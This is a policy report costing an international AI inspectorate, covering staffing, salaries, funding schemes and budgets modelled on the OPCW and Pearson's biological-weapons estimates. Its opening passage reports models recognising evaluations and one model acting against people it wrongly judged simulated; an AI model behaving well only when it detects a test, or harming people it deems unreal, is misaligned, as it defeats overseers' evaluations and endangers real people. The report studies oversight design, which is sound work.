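Repeating the test may not help, because the model could notice the same clue every time.

One remedy is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) imitated the work of a coding assistant inside an AI company closely enough that the models could not reliably distinguish the test from real use. They still listed models' awareness of being tested among the method's limits. Later models may also detect clues that earlier ones missed, and realistic tests have the greatest need for secure isolation.

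Inspectors therefore need evidence that does not depend on fooling the model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently acted against them even in situations where it told researchers, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought that nothing was real.

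Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety when the model recognises that it is being tested. Inspectors can learn more by repeating a task with progressively fewer signs that it is a test. If the model behaves worse as the signs disappear, its earlier good behaviour came at least partly from recognising the test. Inspectors could also compare test results with the company's records of real use and its incident reports, but this would require the kind of access that AISI lacks. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that in November AISI told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. With more staff, an oversight body could run more of these tests, but it would also have to pay for research into better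 ones.

### Recruiting people who could earn far more

AISI pays its specialists up to £145,000 (about $195,000). That is more than the $130,000 an IAEA or OPCW inspector can earn, but far less than the $500,000 or more a senior frontier AI engineer may earn. The institute has still hired more than 100 specialists. According to The New York Times, many turned down multimillion-dollar offers to do a "tour of duty" in government.

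An oversight body would not have to match company salaries to recruit good people, and it might not have to pay much more than the nuclear and chemical inspectorates do. International organisations' salaries are usually free of national income tax, while a British specialist on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 ($119,000) after tax and national insurance. But AISI also offers early access to frontier models, freedom to do research and direct access to the prime minister. A body that only counted chips and checked forms would attract fewer of these specialists.

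AISI had to work around the civil service's pay rules, so it adds a "technical talent allowance" to its specialists' base salaries. An international body that adopted the UN's common pay scale would need a similar exception from the start, and its members might resist paying an engineer more than an experienced diplomat.

Keeping staff may be harder than hiring them. AISI is only three years old, but it had an interim director in mid-2026 and already has a former chief scientist and a former research director, according to its website. Leadership has been less stable at the US centre, where a director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and the successor resigned after a few months. These departures do not establish a turnover rate, but short stays would greatly increase the need for recruits. A team of 100 specialists needs 33 recruits a year if they stay for three years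 on average, and 50 if they stay for two. Under the OPCW's seven-year limit, a team of that size would need only about 14 if everyone served the full term.

Secondments, in which an employer lends staff for a fixed period, could fill some of these posts. An engineer from a frontier laboratory knows what a training run looks like and where somebody might hide one. But an engineer who expects to return may hesitate to embarrass the company, or may take a rival's secrets back to it. It would be safer to have company secondees design tests and train inspectors, and to keep them out of inspections of their employer and its competitors. Governments can lend experts too, but those experts would face the same problem if their own country were under inspection. Academic fellowships suit research on better tests, but a one-year fellow would leave soon after learning the work.

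Conflict-of-interest rules can be expensive for the people they cover. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026. Many of the best candidates own shares in the companies they would be testing, and some would turn down the job if they had to sell. A body could let them keep their shares but bar them from work on those companies. With so few frontier developers, though, it might soon have no one free to test the most important one. Requiring a sale is simpler and easier to defend in public.

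Institutions can also have conflicts of interest. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in free use of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. That may be a good deal for a lab that looks for biological threats, but a body that tested those companies' models would lose credibility if it accepted free use, so it would have to budget for the computing it used.

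Security vetting is a further obstacle. AISI can hire specialists of almost any nationality, but British security clearance usually requires at least two years' UK residence, and the highest level requires ten. An international body could not use one country's system, because China and the United States would each clear few of the other's engineers. It would have to run its own checks and limit the secrets each employee could see.

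### Could a small secretariat rely on other testers?

AISI took almost three years to build its team. A small international secretariat could avoid most of that delay by setting common standards and asking national institutes to do the tests. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 summit. Under this arrangement, governments that could never afford £66 million a year would get test results from a competent laboratory.

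A national institute answers to its government. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the US centre's tasks guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The centre is also the industry's main point of contact with the government. These may be reasonable tasks for an American agency, but other countries would have little reason to accept its judgment of an American company.

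The centre also cannot be sure of publishing what it finds. In June 2026 Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had been directed to stop publishing its test results. By November the centre had stopped publishing them, and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had described plans to move three of its senior officials there. Supporters of the change hope that the centre will gain influence and money, which it needs. But an international secretariat cannot rely on a partner whose government can withhold its findings, however well that partner does the tests.

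The British institute publishes more and has a better reputation, but it depends on companies' goodwill and keeps much of its research private. It is also exposed to domestic politics. Burnham's government broke up the department it belonged to. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, the equivalent of "three generations of frontier AI models".

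A secretariat could reduce the risk of bias by giving each model to two institutes from rival countries, much as the OPCW sends samples to at least two laboratories. If each institute had a 20% chance of missing or hiding a problem, and their failures were independent, both would fail only 4% of the time. But institutes around the world use AISI's free testing software, so two institutes might well miss the same problems. The secretariat could also secretly include models with known dangerous abilities to check whether the institutes detect them.

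The secretariat would still need some testers of its own. Suppose an institute evaluates ten models and falsifies three of the results. If the secretariat repeated two of the ten tests, chosen at random, it would have a 53% chance of repeating at least one with a false result. Repeating five would raise the chance to 92%. Even a small team could therefore make falsification risky if it had the same access to the models as the institute.

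Private auditors, the other candidates, can pay higher salaries and hire faster than governments, but the company they examine is often their customer. Anthropic's four incidents all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Outside testers need inspection too, especially when one firm's error can affect many tests. Some also have ties to developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a chemistry-risk test from Scale, a company in which the AI developer Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. The test may be excellent, but a rival of Meta could reasonably ask for another assessment from an independent tester.

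In September 2026 President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. Reuters reported in December that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check. Each company will choose its own auditor and can look for another if it dislikes the auditor's conclusions.

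An international body could use the same firms on different terms. Developers would pay a fee to the secretariat, which would choose the auditor, change it every few years and receive the full report before the developer could edit it. The auditor would then depend on the secretariat for its next contract, which would deal fairly well with the conflict of interest over payment. The auditor would still need a legal right to test the model. The EU comes closest to providing one, because the Commission can appoint experts and fine a company that refuses them access.

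## Earlier cost estimates and funding plans for verification bodies

An AI oversight body would have to ask governments for money to hire auditors and inspectors before anyone knew what the work cost. Negotiators of the biological weapons protocol faced the same problem in the 1990s. Graham Pearson of the University of Bradford, a former head of Britain's chemical and biological defence laboratory, estimated for them in *An Optimum Organisation* (1998) that the protocol's organisation would need 208 staff and about $30 million a year.

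### Scaling one organisation from another

Pearson started from the OPCW's staff list for 1998, its first full year, and decided post by post how many people a biological organisation would need. He assumed it would make about 100 visits and investigations a year, compared with roughly 300 at the OPCW, and would receive a similar number of declarations. He left out jobs with no biological counterpart, such as overseeing the destruction of stockpiles.

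| Division | OPCW posts | Posts in the biological organisation | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director-general's office, security, legal advice, languages | 85 | 42 | 49% |
| Administration | 77 | 32 | 42% |
| External relations | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| Cooperation and assistance | 11 | 10 | 91% |
| Declarations, analysis, laboratory | 66 | 44 | 67% |
| Visits and investigations | 237 | 70 | 30% |
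| Total | 491 | 208 | 42% |

He then assumed that each division would cost as much per post as it did at the OPCW. For visits and investigations, that gave:

64.4 million guilders × 70/237 ≈ 19.0 million guilders

The total for all divisions was 59.8 million guilders, or $29.9 million at two guilders to the dollar. This was 42% of the OPCW's budget of 140.8 million guilders, a share Pearson later rounded to half. The share looks closer to half in his 1998 table because he converted the two totals at different exchange rates.

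Pearson made the deepest cuts to posts that depend on visits. He reduced the number of inspectors from 211 to 60, the mission-planning centre from 21 people to six, and the travel office from seven to two. But he kept all seven confidentiality posts, all four in the laboratory and 18 of the 23 in languages, because staff have to protect and translate a declaration whether or not anyone visits the site. Visits fell by two-thirds but posts outside the visits division fell by only 46%, so the cost per visit rose by 27%, from about 469,000 guilders to 598,000.

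In *The Emerging Protocol*, Pearson (1999) checked the estimate against two more years of OPCW experience. He raised the total to about 220 posts and kept the cost at $30 million. He argued that the inspectorate could not be much smaller, because an OPCW exercise simulating an investigation of a chemical attack had used 24 inspectors. He thought an organisation needed 72 inspectors to be sure of having 24 available at any time, given leave, training and sickness.

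Routine visits would have needed far fewer. With teams of four, two days at each site and three days for the journey, 100 visits take:

100 × 4 × (2 + 3) = 2,000 person-days

OPCW inspectors were due to spend about 66 days each on missions in 1998. At that rate, about 30 people could have made those visits, so more than half of the minimum of 72 inspectors would be on the payroll for an emergency that might never happen. Pearson's own staff list had 60 inspectors, 12 fewer than that minimum.

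The 100 visits are the weakest number in the estimate. In 1999 Pearson suggested visiting former weapons plants and biodefence sites every 18 months, vaccine plants every three years and the highest-security laboratories every ten. That comes to 102 visits a year for the 273 such sites he could count. But he expected about 2,500 declared sites in all. Visiting the other 2,227 once a decade, the lowest frequency he proposed, would add 223 visits a year, for a total of 325, more than the OPCW made.

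Pearson recognised that his inspection frequencies would require more than 100 visits, but he did not change the budget. He also argued against setting a limit in the treaty, for which negotiators were considering 30, 75 or 140 visits. His $30 million is a fair estimate of what 100 visits would have cost, but it is not based on a chosen detection probability. If inspectors visited 100 of 2,500 sites at random each year and had a 50% chance of recognising a violation at a site they visited, they would have a 2% chance of catching a single violator each year.

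A United States working paper from December 2024, *Possible Structure/Functions of a BWC Implementation Organization*, also compared a possible biological organisation with the OPCW. The United States expected that the new organisation's staff and budget could be "substantially lower" than the OPCW's, but gave no calculation.

### What the OPCW's planners got wrong

Pearson's method also depends on the OPCW's budget being a sound starting point, but in January 1998 the organisation was less than nine months old. Its planners had estimated its budget fairly well. According to GAO's *Arms Control* (1994), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the preparatory commission roughly estimated that the United States would contribute $20 million a year. The United States was paying 25% at the time, which implies a total of about $80 million. The 1998 budget was about $70 million. In euros, it was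 still much the same in 2002, at about €62 million, and members raised it to €75.7 million for 2005.

The estimates were less accurate about support staff. The preparatory commission approved 373 posts, including 140 for inspectors. By 1998 the organisation had 71 more inspectors, whom it had always planned to recruit in a second group. But it had also added 47 other posts, which increased the number of staff who were not inspectors by 20%.

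Daniel Feakes, who later ran the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, wrote *The Future BTWC Organisation* (1999) after spending 16 months at the OPCW. The paper reports that OPCW inspections cost less than planned because smaller teams spent fewer days at each site and could visit several sites on one trip. The allowance for transporting and using inspection equipment fell from 5 million guilders in 1998 to 309,000 in 1999.

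Paperwork took much more effort than expected. In the first 18 months, governments submitted 24,357 pages of declarations and classified 93% of them. The planners had counted on software to process these pages, but it was not ready, so staff handled them on paper under strict secrecy rules. The organisation also had to obtain 20,000 visas from 87 countries for its 209 inspectors. Training each inspector cost nearly 100,000 guilders, or about $49,000.

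These details suggest that Pearson cut some offices too far. The OPCW's planning centre had 21 people because somebody had to be on duty day and night. Keeping one desk staffed around the clock takes about five people, so Pearson's six could have covered little more than one desk. An AI body would need to be at least as careful with paperwork, since the location and size of a data centre may themselves be secret.

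The OPCW forecast its income less accurately than its costs. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002) shows that the OPCW budgeted for $23.5 million in repayments from countries that were destroying chemical weapons between 1997 and 2001. It invoiced $15.1 million and had collected $12.1 million by the end of 2001, about half of the budgeted amount. Some of the shortfall arose because destruction plants opened late and needed fewer inspections, but the OPCW also sent invoices late and sometimes made errors in them.

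An organisation's budget also leaves out much of the cost of verification. The United States spent $98.7 million on research into inspection tools between 1989 and 1993, mostly before the preparatory commission existed, and planned to spend another $85 million from 1994 to 1999. Over the same six years, it expected to spend $462 million on hosting and carrying out inspections under its chemical weapons agreements, more than four times its expected contributions to the OPCW and the preparatory commission.

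The UN special commission that inspected Iraq spent about $27 million in cash in 1997, but governments lent it 120 of its roughly 160 staff, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. Pearson put the full cost at around $100 million a year. An AI body that borrowed engineers and computers could also look cheaper than it was, and it would lose them if the lenders changed their minds.

### A price range for an AI body

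Justin Curl, then a law student at Harvard, made a looser comparison for AI in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (2024). He reviewed the budgets of 20 international organisations, grouped them by function and estimated what an AI organisation with each function would cost.

| Function | Estimated cost per year |
|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5 million to $50 million |
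| Political coordination | $50 million to $500 million |
| Enforcing standards | $50 million to $500 million |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million to $1 billion |
| Joint research | $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Sharing AI's benefits | $1 billion to $10 billion |

A body that verifies compliance fits best under enforcing standards, where the top of the cost range is ten times the bottom. That range is too wide for a finance ministry to use, as estimates made before a treaty takes effect often are. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) put the annual cost to the United States of a chemical weapons agreement with the Soviet Union at $15 million to $70 million. Although the two presidents had already signed the agreement and the agencies that would carry it out had helped the office, it could not say how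 many inspections there would be.

The budgets of existing verification bodies fit Curl's range fairly well. At the July 2025 exchange rate, the OPCW's 2026 budget is about $97 million and the test-ban organisation's about $149 million. The IAEA's regular budget, at roughly $515 million, is slightly above that range, though only 39% of it pays for nuclear verification.

This is a weak test, because Curl based his ranges on the budgets of existing organisations, which partly reflect what members were willing to pay. The OPCW and IAEA budgets have had years of zero nominal growth, so an estimate based on them carries over any underfunding. Curl's method also does not take into account the number of data centres, chips or models to be checked. Pearson's estimate used a doubtful number of visits, but a reader can replace that number and recalculate.

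Budgets based on older treaties may also be too low, because they rest on the untested assumption that an AI body could pay its staff what nuclear and chemical inspectors earn. A hundred such inspectors at $130,000 each cost $13 million a year, while a hundred senior AI engineers at $500,000 each would cost $50 million, the whole of Curl's lower figure. The British institute's recruitment shows that an AI body might not need to pay that much.

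Curl doubts that money is the main obstacle to enforcing standards. He asks why a country that controls part of the chip supply chain, and can set rules with a few allies, would defer to an international agency, however large its budget.

The September 2026 call for a new institution includes no budget, and the technical work from 2026 that gives prices does so only for individual tools. For example, Avellar and Grunewald's estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year would cover the servers that check where chips are, but not visits to data centres when a chip fails to respond.

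### Who would pay

The simplest plan is to charge members according to the UN's scale of assessments, as the OPCW does. On the scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22% and China about 20%. These are also the two countries where an AI body would have most to inspect. If both withheld their money, the body would lose 42% of its income, and a reserve worth six weeks of spending would last:

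6 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 14 weeks

Even that assumes everyone else pays on time. Small debtors matter much less than the United States, whose arrears account for most of the OPCW's shortfall in 2026. GAO found that 30 OPCW members had not paid for at least two years as of August 2002, but together they owed less than $1 million, when the annual budget was about $54 million.

The OPCW's early years show that an inspectorate can depend for money on the states it inspects. By June 2002, countries with chemical weapons facilities owed the organisation more than $2 million for inspections, including $1.4 million from the United States. The United States and Russia had often paid such bills several years late. GAO attributed the delays to difficulty in finding the money at home, so they may not have been deliberate, but they still left the inspectorate short of cash.

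In April 2002 the United States led the successful effort to remove the OPCW's director-general (Congressional Research Service, 2002). It then offered $2 million in extra funding, which the organisation could spend only on activities the United States agreed to. As the largest contributor, the United States could withhold its dues and also choose what its donations paid for.

Donations make this influence easier to use. More than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions, and Curl reports that some observers blamed its slowness in declaring the coronavirus emergency on fear of losing Chinese contributions. He recommends that an AI organisation be able to carry out its core functions even if every donor withdrew. For donations to its other work, he recommends limits proposed by the legal scholar Kristina Daugirdas: a minimum number of donors for each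 project, a cap on any one donor's share, and a list of the conditions that donors may attach. Under these rules, a body could accept donations for training or a new laboratory, but would pay its inspectors from assessed contributions.

### Charging by compute

Curl also wants a member's bill to reflect what it gets from the organisation. The International Maritime Organization charges according to the size of a country's merchant fleet, and the World Trade Organization according to its share of trade. The closest equivalent for AI would be a charge based on each country's share of the world's AI chips. Using Koopmanschap and Barten's count of 20.2 million chips, a budget of $100 million would cost:

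$100 million ÷ 20.2 million ≈ $5 per chip per year

Countries with more chips would pay more, which seems fair because they would also need more inspections. The charge would add little to governments' existing reasons for declaring too few chips, because hiding 100,000 would save only about $500,000 a year, which is tiny compared with the price of the chips.

Keeping chip counts secret is a bigger difficulty. If the charge per chip were public, anyone who saw a country's bill could calculate how many chips it had declared. The body could instead set charges for broad bands of chip counts, though this would be somewhat less fair.

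Charging by compute would also make the body more dependent on whoever has the most chips. A country with a hypothetical 60% of them would owe 60% of the budget, nearly three times the highest share on the UN scale. Curl recommends a cap for this kind of assessment. With a cap of 22%, the other members would pay 78% of the budget while having only 40% of the chips, so contributions would no longer be strictly proportional to compute. Those members might accept this if they valued the inspections as protection against the largest developers.

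### Fees from companies

Companies could pay part of the cost. Curl counts about 45 with the resources to build their own foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend. If national laws required each of them to have an audit at about $200,000, fees would raise:

45 × $200,000 = $9 million a year

Curl rounds this to $10 million, which would cover 18% of the cost of the cheapest enforcement body in his range and 2% of the cost of the most expensive. It may not even cover the audits, since $200,000 would pay one engineer earning $500,000 a year for less than five months.

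Governments could set the fee much higher. Curl notes that companies listed on American stock exchanges spend an average of $2.2 million a year complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a law on financial reporting. If the 45 AI companies each paid that much, the body would receive $99 million a year, slightly more than the OPCW's budget. The largest developers could afford this, but some smaller developers might struggle. A fee based on training compute would spread the burden better.

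Relying on fees for most of the budget would be unusual. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, gets about a fifth of its budget from publications and filing fees. Fees would also make the body depend on a few dozen companies instead of two governments, and many of those companies are in the same two countries. This dependence is less dangerous if national law fixes the amount, makes it payable in advance and requires companies to pay regardless of what the auditors find. A government could still repeal the law, but it would have to do so openly, whereas it can withhold a contribution by missing a deadline.

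### When a member does not pay

Curl would be lenient with members that cannot pay, as the physics laboratory CERN was in 2011, when it suspended Greece's fees during the country's debt crisis without expelling it. If members refuse to pay, he suggests suspending benefits such as scientific reports, model evaluations or emergency help.

An inspectorate has to choose its penalties for unpaid contributions carefully, because a government with something to hide would be glad to lose its inspections. It could keep inspecting a debtor's sites but stop giving the debtor its findings about other countries. That would hurt a large power only if the findings included something its own intelligence agencies did not know. The inspectorate would still need enough cash to pay for inspections until the debtor paid.

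## An estimate of staff, budget and equipment for an AI body

How much cash an inspectorate needs depends on how many people it employs. The estimate below is an original one. It takes its inputs from existing inspectorates where possible and marks the others as guesses, so that a reader can replace them. It starts from a formula for staffing:

inspectors = sites × visits a year × team size × days per person per visit ÷ days a year that an inspector can give to inspections

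### Checking the formula against the OPCW

The OPCW's 2024 figures provide a test. Its staff made 229 inspections that year, 200 of them at industrial sites, and also went on non-routine missions. According to OPCW (2025), all this took 3,530 inspector-days. If an inspector could give 150 days a year to inspections, which sounds reasonable for a full-time job, the organisation would have needed:

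3,530 ÷ 150 ≈ 24 inspectors

It employs about 100 inspectors, so the formula is wrong by a factor of four unless the last input changes. The average inspector spent about 35 days on inspections and missions.

Part of the gap is travel and paperwork. The 137 visits to "other" chemical plants took 8.3 inspector-days each, or about two days per person for a team of four, so the count probably leaves out much of the travel, preparation and reporting. Training also takes time. By late November 2024, the Inspectorate Division had provided or joined 52 courses with a combined 2,341 training days (OPCW (2024)), which would be 23 days per inspector if only inspectors had attended. The OPCW also has to keep people ready for emergencies, and its training requirements cover challenge inspections.

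IAEA inspectors average about 51 days at nuclear sites. An AI body with a full programme of routine visits could probably match that, so 50 days on site is a better planning figure than 150.

### From 100 sites to 200

A simple starting case has 100 data centres, four visits a year, teams of five, and 12 days of work per person for each visit:

100 × 4 × 5 × 12 ÷ 150 = 160 inspectors

If inspectors make up a fifth of the staff, as at the OPCW, the body would employ 800 people. At $200,000 each, the staff would cost $160 million a year, not counting equipment, compute and specialist pay.

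The 150 days are defensible here only if the 12 days include travel, preparation and the report. Counting only time on site, at four days per visit and 50 days a year, gives the same result, since 4 ÷ 50 and 12 ÷ 150 are both 0.08. Four days also fits the OPCW's experience with its more demanding industrial visits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, an American guide for chemical companies, gives 96 hours as the normal limit for inspecting a Schedule 2 plant. In 2024, Schedule 2 inspections took an average of 18 inspector-days. Five people spending four days at a data centre would use 20 inspector-days, including about six to check a random sample of chips.

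The number of sites needs a larger correction. Epoch AI, a research group that studies data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, lists 99 AI data centres with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, the power available to the computers themselves. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that they hold 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%. If the rest sat in sites of similar size, the world total would be:

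99 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 215 sites

The estimate ranges from about 125 to 330 sites. The true number could be higher, because the missing sites are probably smaller than the listed ones. Epoch AI warns that data centres below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. It also notes that Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious cooling fans outside.

The estimate uses 200 sites, which doubles the number of inspectors to 320. Support staff do not have to grow as fast as inspectors, so the total can be lower than the 1,600 people needed to keep inspectors at a fifth of the staff. When Pearson adapted the OPCW's staff list for a biological organisation, he removed 151 inspectors and 132 other posts, or nearly one other post per inspector. At about that ratio, adding 220 inspectors and 220 support staff to the OPCW's 500 staff gives 940. The body would also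 need model evaluators but could drop some of the OPCW's chemical work, so 1,000 is a fair total.

The $200,000 figure is close to the OPCW's 2026 budget per employee, which is about $194,000, including travel, offices and meetings. The OPCW's vacancy notice *Inspector (P-3)* lists the job at grade P-3, in the middle of the UN's professional scale. Frontier AI engineers will not work for that pay, so the estimate adds $200,000 a year for each model evaluator and each chip or network engineer. That is a guess, somewhere between what the British institute and companies pay.

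### Three sizes of body

The smallest body would be a support unit that collects declarations from 200 sites every quarter. If we guess that each of the 800 declarations a year takes two days to log and check for gaps, the work needs about seven people. A middle-sized body would verify only that the 100 largest declared data centres hold the chips their owners declared. A full inspectorate would cover 200 sites, check what the chips are doing, test models and carry out challenge inspections.

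| Staff | Support unit | Chip-counting body | Full inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site inspectors | 0 | 48 | 320 |
| Model evaluators | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Chip and network engineers | 0 | 12 | 60 |
| Instrument technicians | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Analysts of declarations and satellite images | 7 | 24 | 100 |
| Computer and building security | 5 | 14 | 80 |
| Lawyers, mission planners, translators | 3 | 18 | 110 |
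| Management and administration | 5 | 24 | 150 |
| Total | 20 | 150 | 1,000 |

The numbers of inspectors come from the formula, and the number of evaluators is based on the British institute's size. Most of the other rows are judgments, informed by the OPCW's experience that it takes about five people to staff a desk day and night.

| Annual cost, $ million | Support unit | Chip-counting body | Full inspectorate |
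|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, travel and offices | 4 | 30 | 200 |
| Extra pay for specialists | 0 | 2.4 | 36 |
| Extra cost of meetings | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Test compute | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Upkeep of instruments at sites | 0 | 4.5 | 30 |
| Servers that check chips' locations | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Secure computing | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| Chip laboratory and satellite images | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Total, rounded | 7 | 58 | 340 |

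Both larger bodies fall within Curl's range of $50 million to $500 million for enforcing standards, though the chip-counting body barely does. The full inspectorate would cost about three and a half times as much as the OPCW.

#### What the support unit could do

With 20 people and $7 million a year, the support unit would be five times the size of the Biological Weapons Convention's. It could show which governments had filed and return incomplete forms. If the OPCW's experience is a guide, many filings would be late or contain errors. In 2024, 102 governments sent the OPCW annual declarations of past activities, and only 76 met the deadline. When the OPCW compared 807 of the larger chemical shipments declared for 2023, the sending and receiving countries' figures disagreed for 567 of them. Because of mistakes in declarations, its inspectors also went to three plants that did not qualify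 for inspection.

The $7 million would not be wasted, because clean declarations would save a later inspectorate a lot of work. But the unit could not verify that a declaration was true.

#### What the chip-counting body could verify

Two visits a year to each of 100 sites, by teams of four who stay three days, would take 2,400 inspector-days a year. If each inspector works 50 of those days, the body would need 48 inspectors. On each visit, they would check a random sample of 295 chips and authenticate each one electronically. A sample of that size would usually reveal a shortage of 1%. They would spend the rest of the visit on seals, cameras and shipping records.

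Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. The body could therefore agree on procedures with each company once and reuse them at dozens of sites. But all five companies are American, so a refusal by the US government would stop most of the body's work.

Analysts could also compare declarations with satellite images, though only roughly. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. If a site declared 100 megawatts, an actual capacity of 300 would stand out, but 130 probably would not.

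This body could report with some confidence that the declared chips were in place. It could not establish whether those chips were training a forbidden model, or find chips at undeclared sites, and the 100 sites might hold less than half of the world's AI compute. Covering 50 sites instead of 100 would cut the budget by only a fifth. The body would need 24 fewer inspectors, about 24 fewer support staff and fewer instruments, but it would still need lawyers, a secure network and a night guard.

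#### What the full inspectorate could verify

The full inspectorate would make 800 visits a year and monitor sites with instruments between visits. On the assumptions used earlier, four visits a year to a declared site give at most a 94% chance of catching a year-long violation, but only a 16% chance of catching a 29-day training run. The inspectorate would therefore have to rely mainly on power meters, network taps and re-run samples to detect short runs, and some of these tools are not ready.

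The body could carry out several challenge inspections a year with its regular inspectors by postponing routine visits. A team of 24 working for ten days would use 240 inspector-days, or 1.5% of the annual total. Specialists would be harder to spare. The OPCW trains some of its inspectors as experts in evidence gathering or in health and safety, and an AI team would similarly need someone who can interview frightened engineers and someone who can preserve server records.

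Its 120 evaluators could test perhaps 15 to 20 models a year at the British institute's pace. They would find some dangerous abilities but could not certify that a model was safe. The inspectorate would also be poor at finding small hidden sites, and it could not enter any site if the host government refused.

#### Equipment and compute

For the full inspectorate, the estimate allows 4,000 AI chips in guarded rooms, 1,000 for repeating samples of training runs and 3,000 for model evaluation. The first group could repeat 1% of a 10²⁶-operation run about 12 times a year. At roughly one kilowatt per chip, the whole set draws four megawatts. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $38 million per megawatt, so:

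4 × $38 million = $152 million

About $104 million of this pays for servers and networking. Replacing them every four years costs $26 million a year, and electricity adds about $4 million. The true price would probably be higher, because the body would buy in small quantities and need walls and guards that a commercial site does not.

AI chips become outdated faster than the equipment treaty organisations usually buy. The OPCW, for example, expects to keep between €1.3 million and €1.8 million in its fund for major capital investment. If an AI body replaced its chips as slowly as a chemical laboratory replaces its instruments, it would soon be unable to run the models it had to test.

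The cost of instruments at each site is the least certain figure in the budget, since no one yet sells a network tap that rival governments both trust. The estimate allows $1 million per site for the full inspectorate and $300,000 per site for the chip-counting body's seals and cameras, with annual upkeep at 15% of the purchase cost. For comparison, the test-ban organisation has spent about $1.9 million on each monitoring station. If instruments cost $3 million per site, the full inspectorate would need another $400 million at the start and another $60 million each year.

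The secure computing has to protect companies' secrets and the body's own findings. The OPCW's *Financial Statements of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (2025) describe a new secure environment for the organisation's most sensitive data, which replaced an older restricted network in 2024. The OPCW also monitors staff access and trains staff to handle secrets. It still recorded ten errors by member governments in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before. An AI body should therefore send members its findings with as little of the underlying data as possible.

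#### Money needed before the first full year

| Start-up cost, $ million | Support unit | Chip-counting body | Full inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff during build-up | 2 | 32 | 472 |
| Instruments at sites | 0 | 30 | 200 |
| Test compute | 0 | 0 | 152 |
| Secure computing | 3 | 15 | 50 |
| Laboratory and building security | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| Inspector training | 0 | 5 | 32 |
| Subtotal, rounded | 5 | 100 | 960 |
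| Cash reserve | 3.5 | 29 | 170 |

The staff costs are based on headcount rising steadily over one year for the support unit, two for the chip-counting body and four for the full inspectorate. The training figure is twice what the OPCW paid per inspector in the 1990s, to allow for inflation. The full inspectorate's laboratory would cost about as much as the OPCW's new training and research centre.

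The cash reserve equals six months of spending. If the United States and China together owed 42% of the budget and both stopped paying, the reserve would cover the shortfall for about 14 months. The OPCW collected 94.6% of its assessed contributions for 2024 but was missing a quarter of its budget two years later, so a high collection rate in one year is a poor predictor of the rate in later years.

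These budgets leave out what inspections would cost host governments and the companies inspected. In the United States, a government team accompanies OPCW inspectors, can arrive early to help the company prepare, and seeks a warrant if the company refuses entry. If five officials spent five days on each of 800 data-centre visits, the host governments would need about 90 full-time staff between them. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires chemical plants to report their inspection costs within 90 days, including staff time, legal fees and any lost production.

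### What changes the total most

The estimate multiplies sites, visits, team size and days per visit, so doubling any of them has the same effect on the number of inspectors. The most important assumptions are therefore those that could plausibly change the most. The table changes one assumption at a time for the full inspectorate. In every row except the last, adding or removing an inspector also adds or removes one support post.

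| Assumption | Inspectors | Total staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | 320 | 1,000 | $340 million |
| One visit a year, with twice the instruments | 80 | 580 | $286 million |
| AI agents do half the analysis and some paperwork | 267 | 844 | $314 million |
| Inspectors spend 35 days a year on site | 457 | 1,274 | $395 million |
| Chip engineers and evaluators cost $1 million each | 320 | 1,000 | $448 million |
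| 500 sites | 800 | 1,960 | $577 million |
| Weekly visits | 4,160 | 8,680 | $1.9 billion |
| Thirty inspectors always present at every site | 10,000 | 10,680 | $2.3 billion |

The estimate depends most on how much time inspectors spend at each site. A permanent presence of 30 inspectors, as at Votkinsk, takes about 50 employees per site to cover days off, so 200 sites would need 10,000. The cost in the table is too low for such a plan because it adds no support staff for the extra inspectors.

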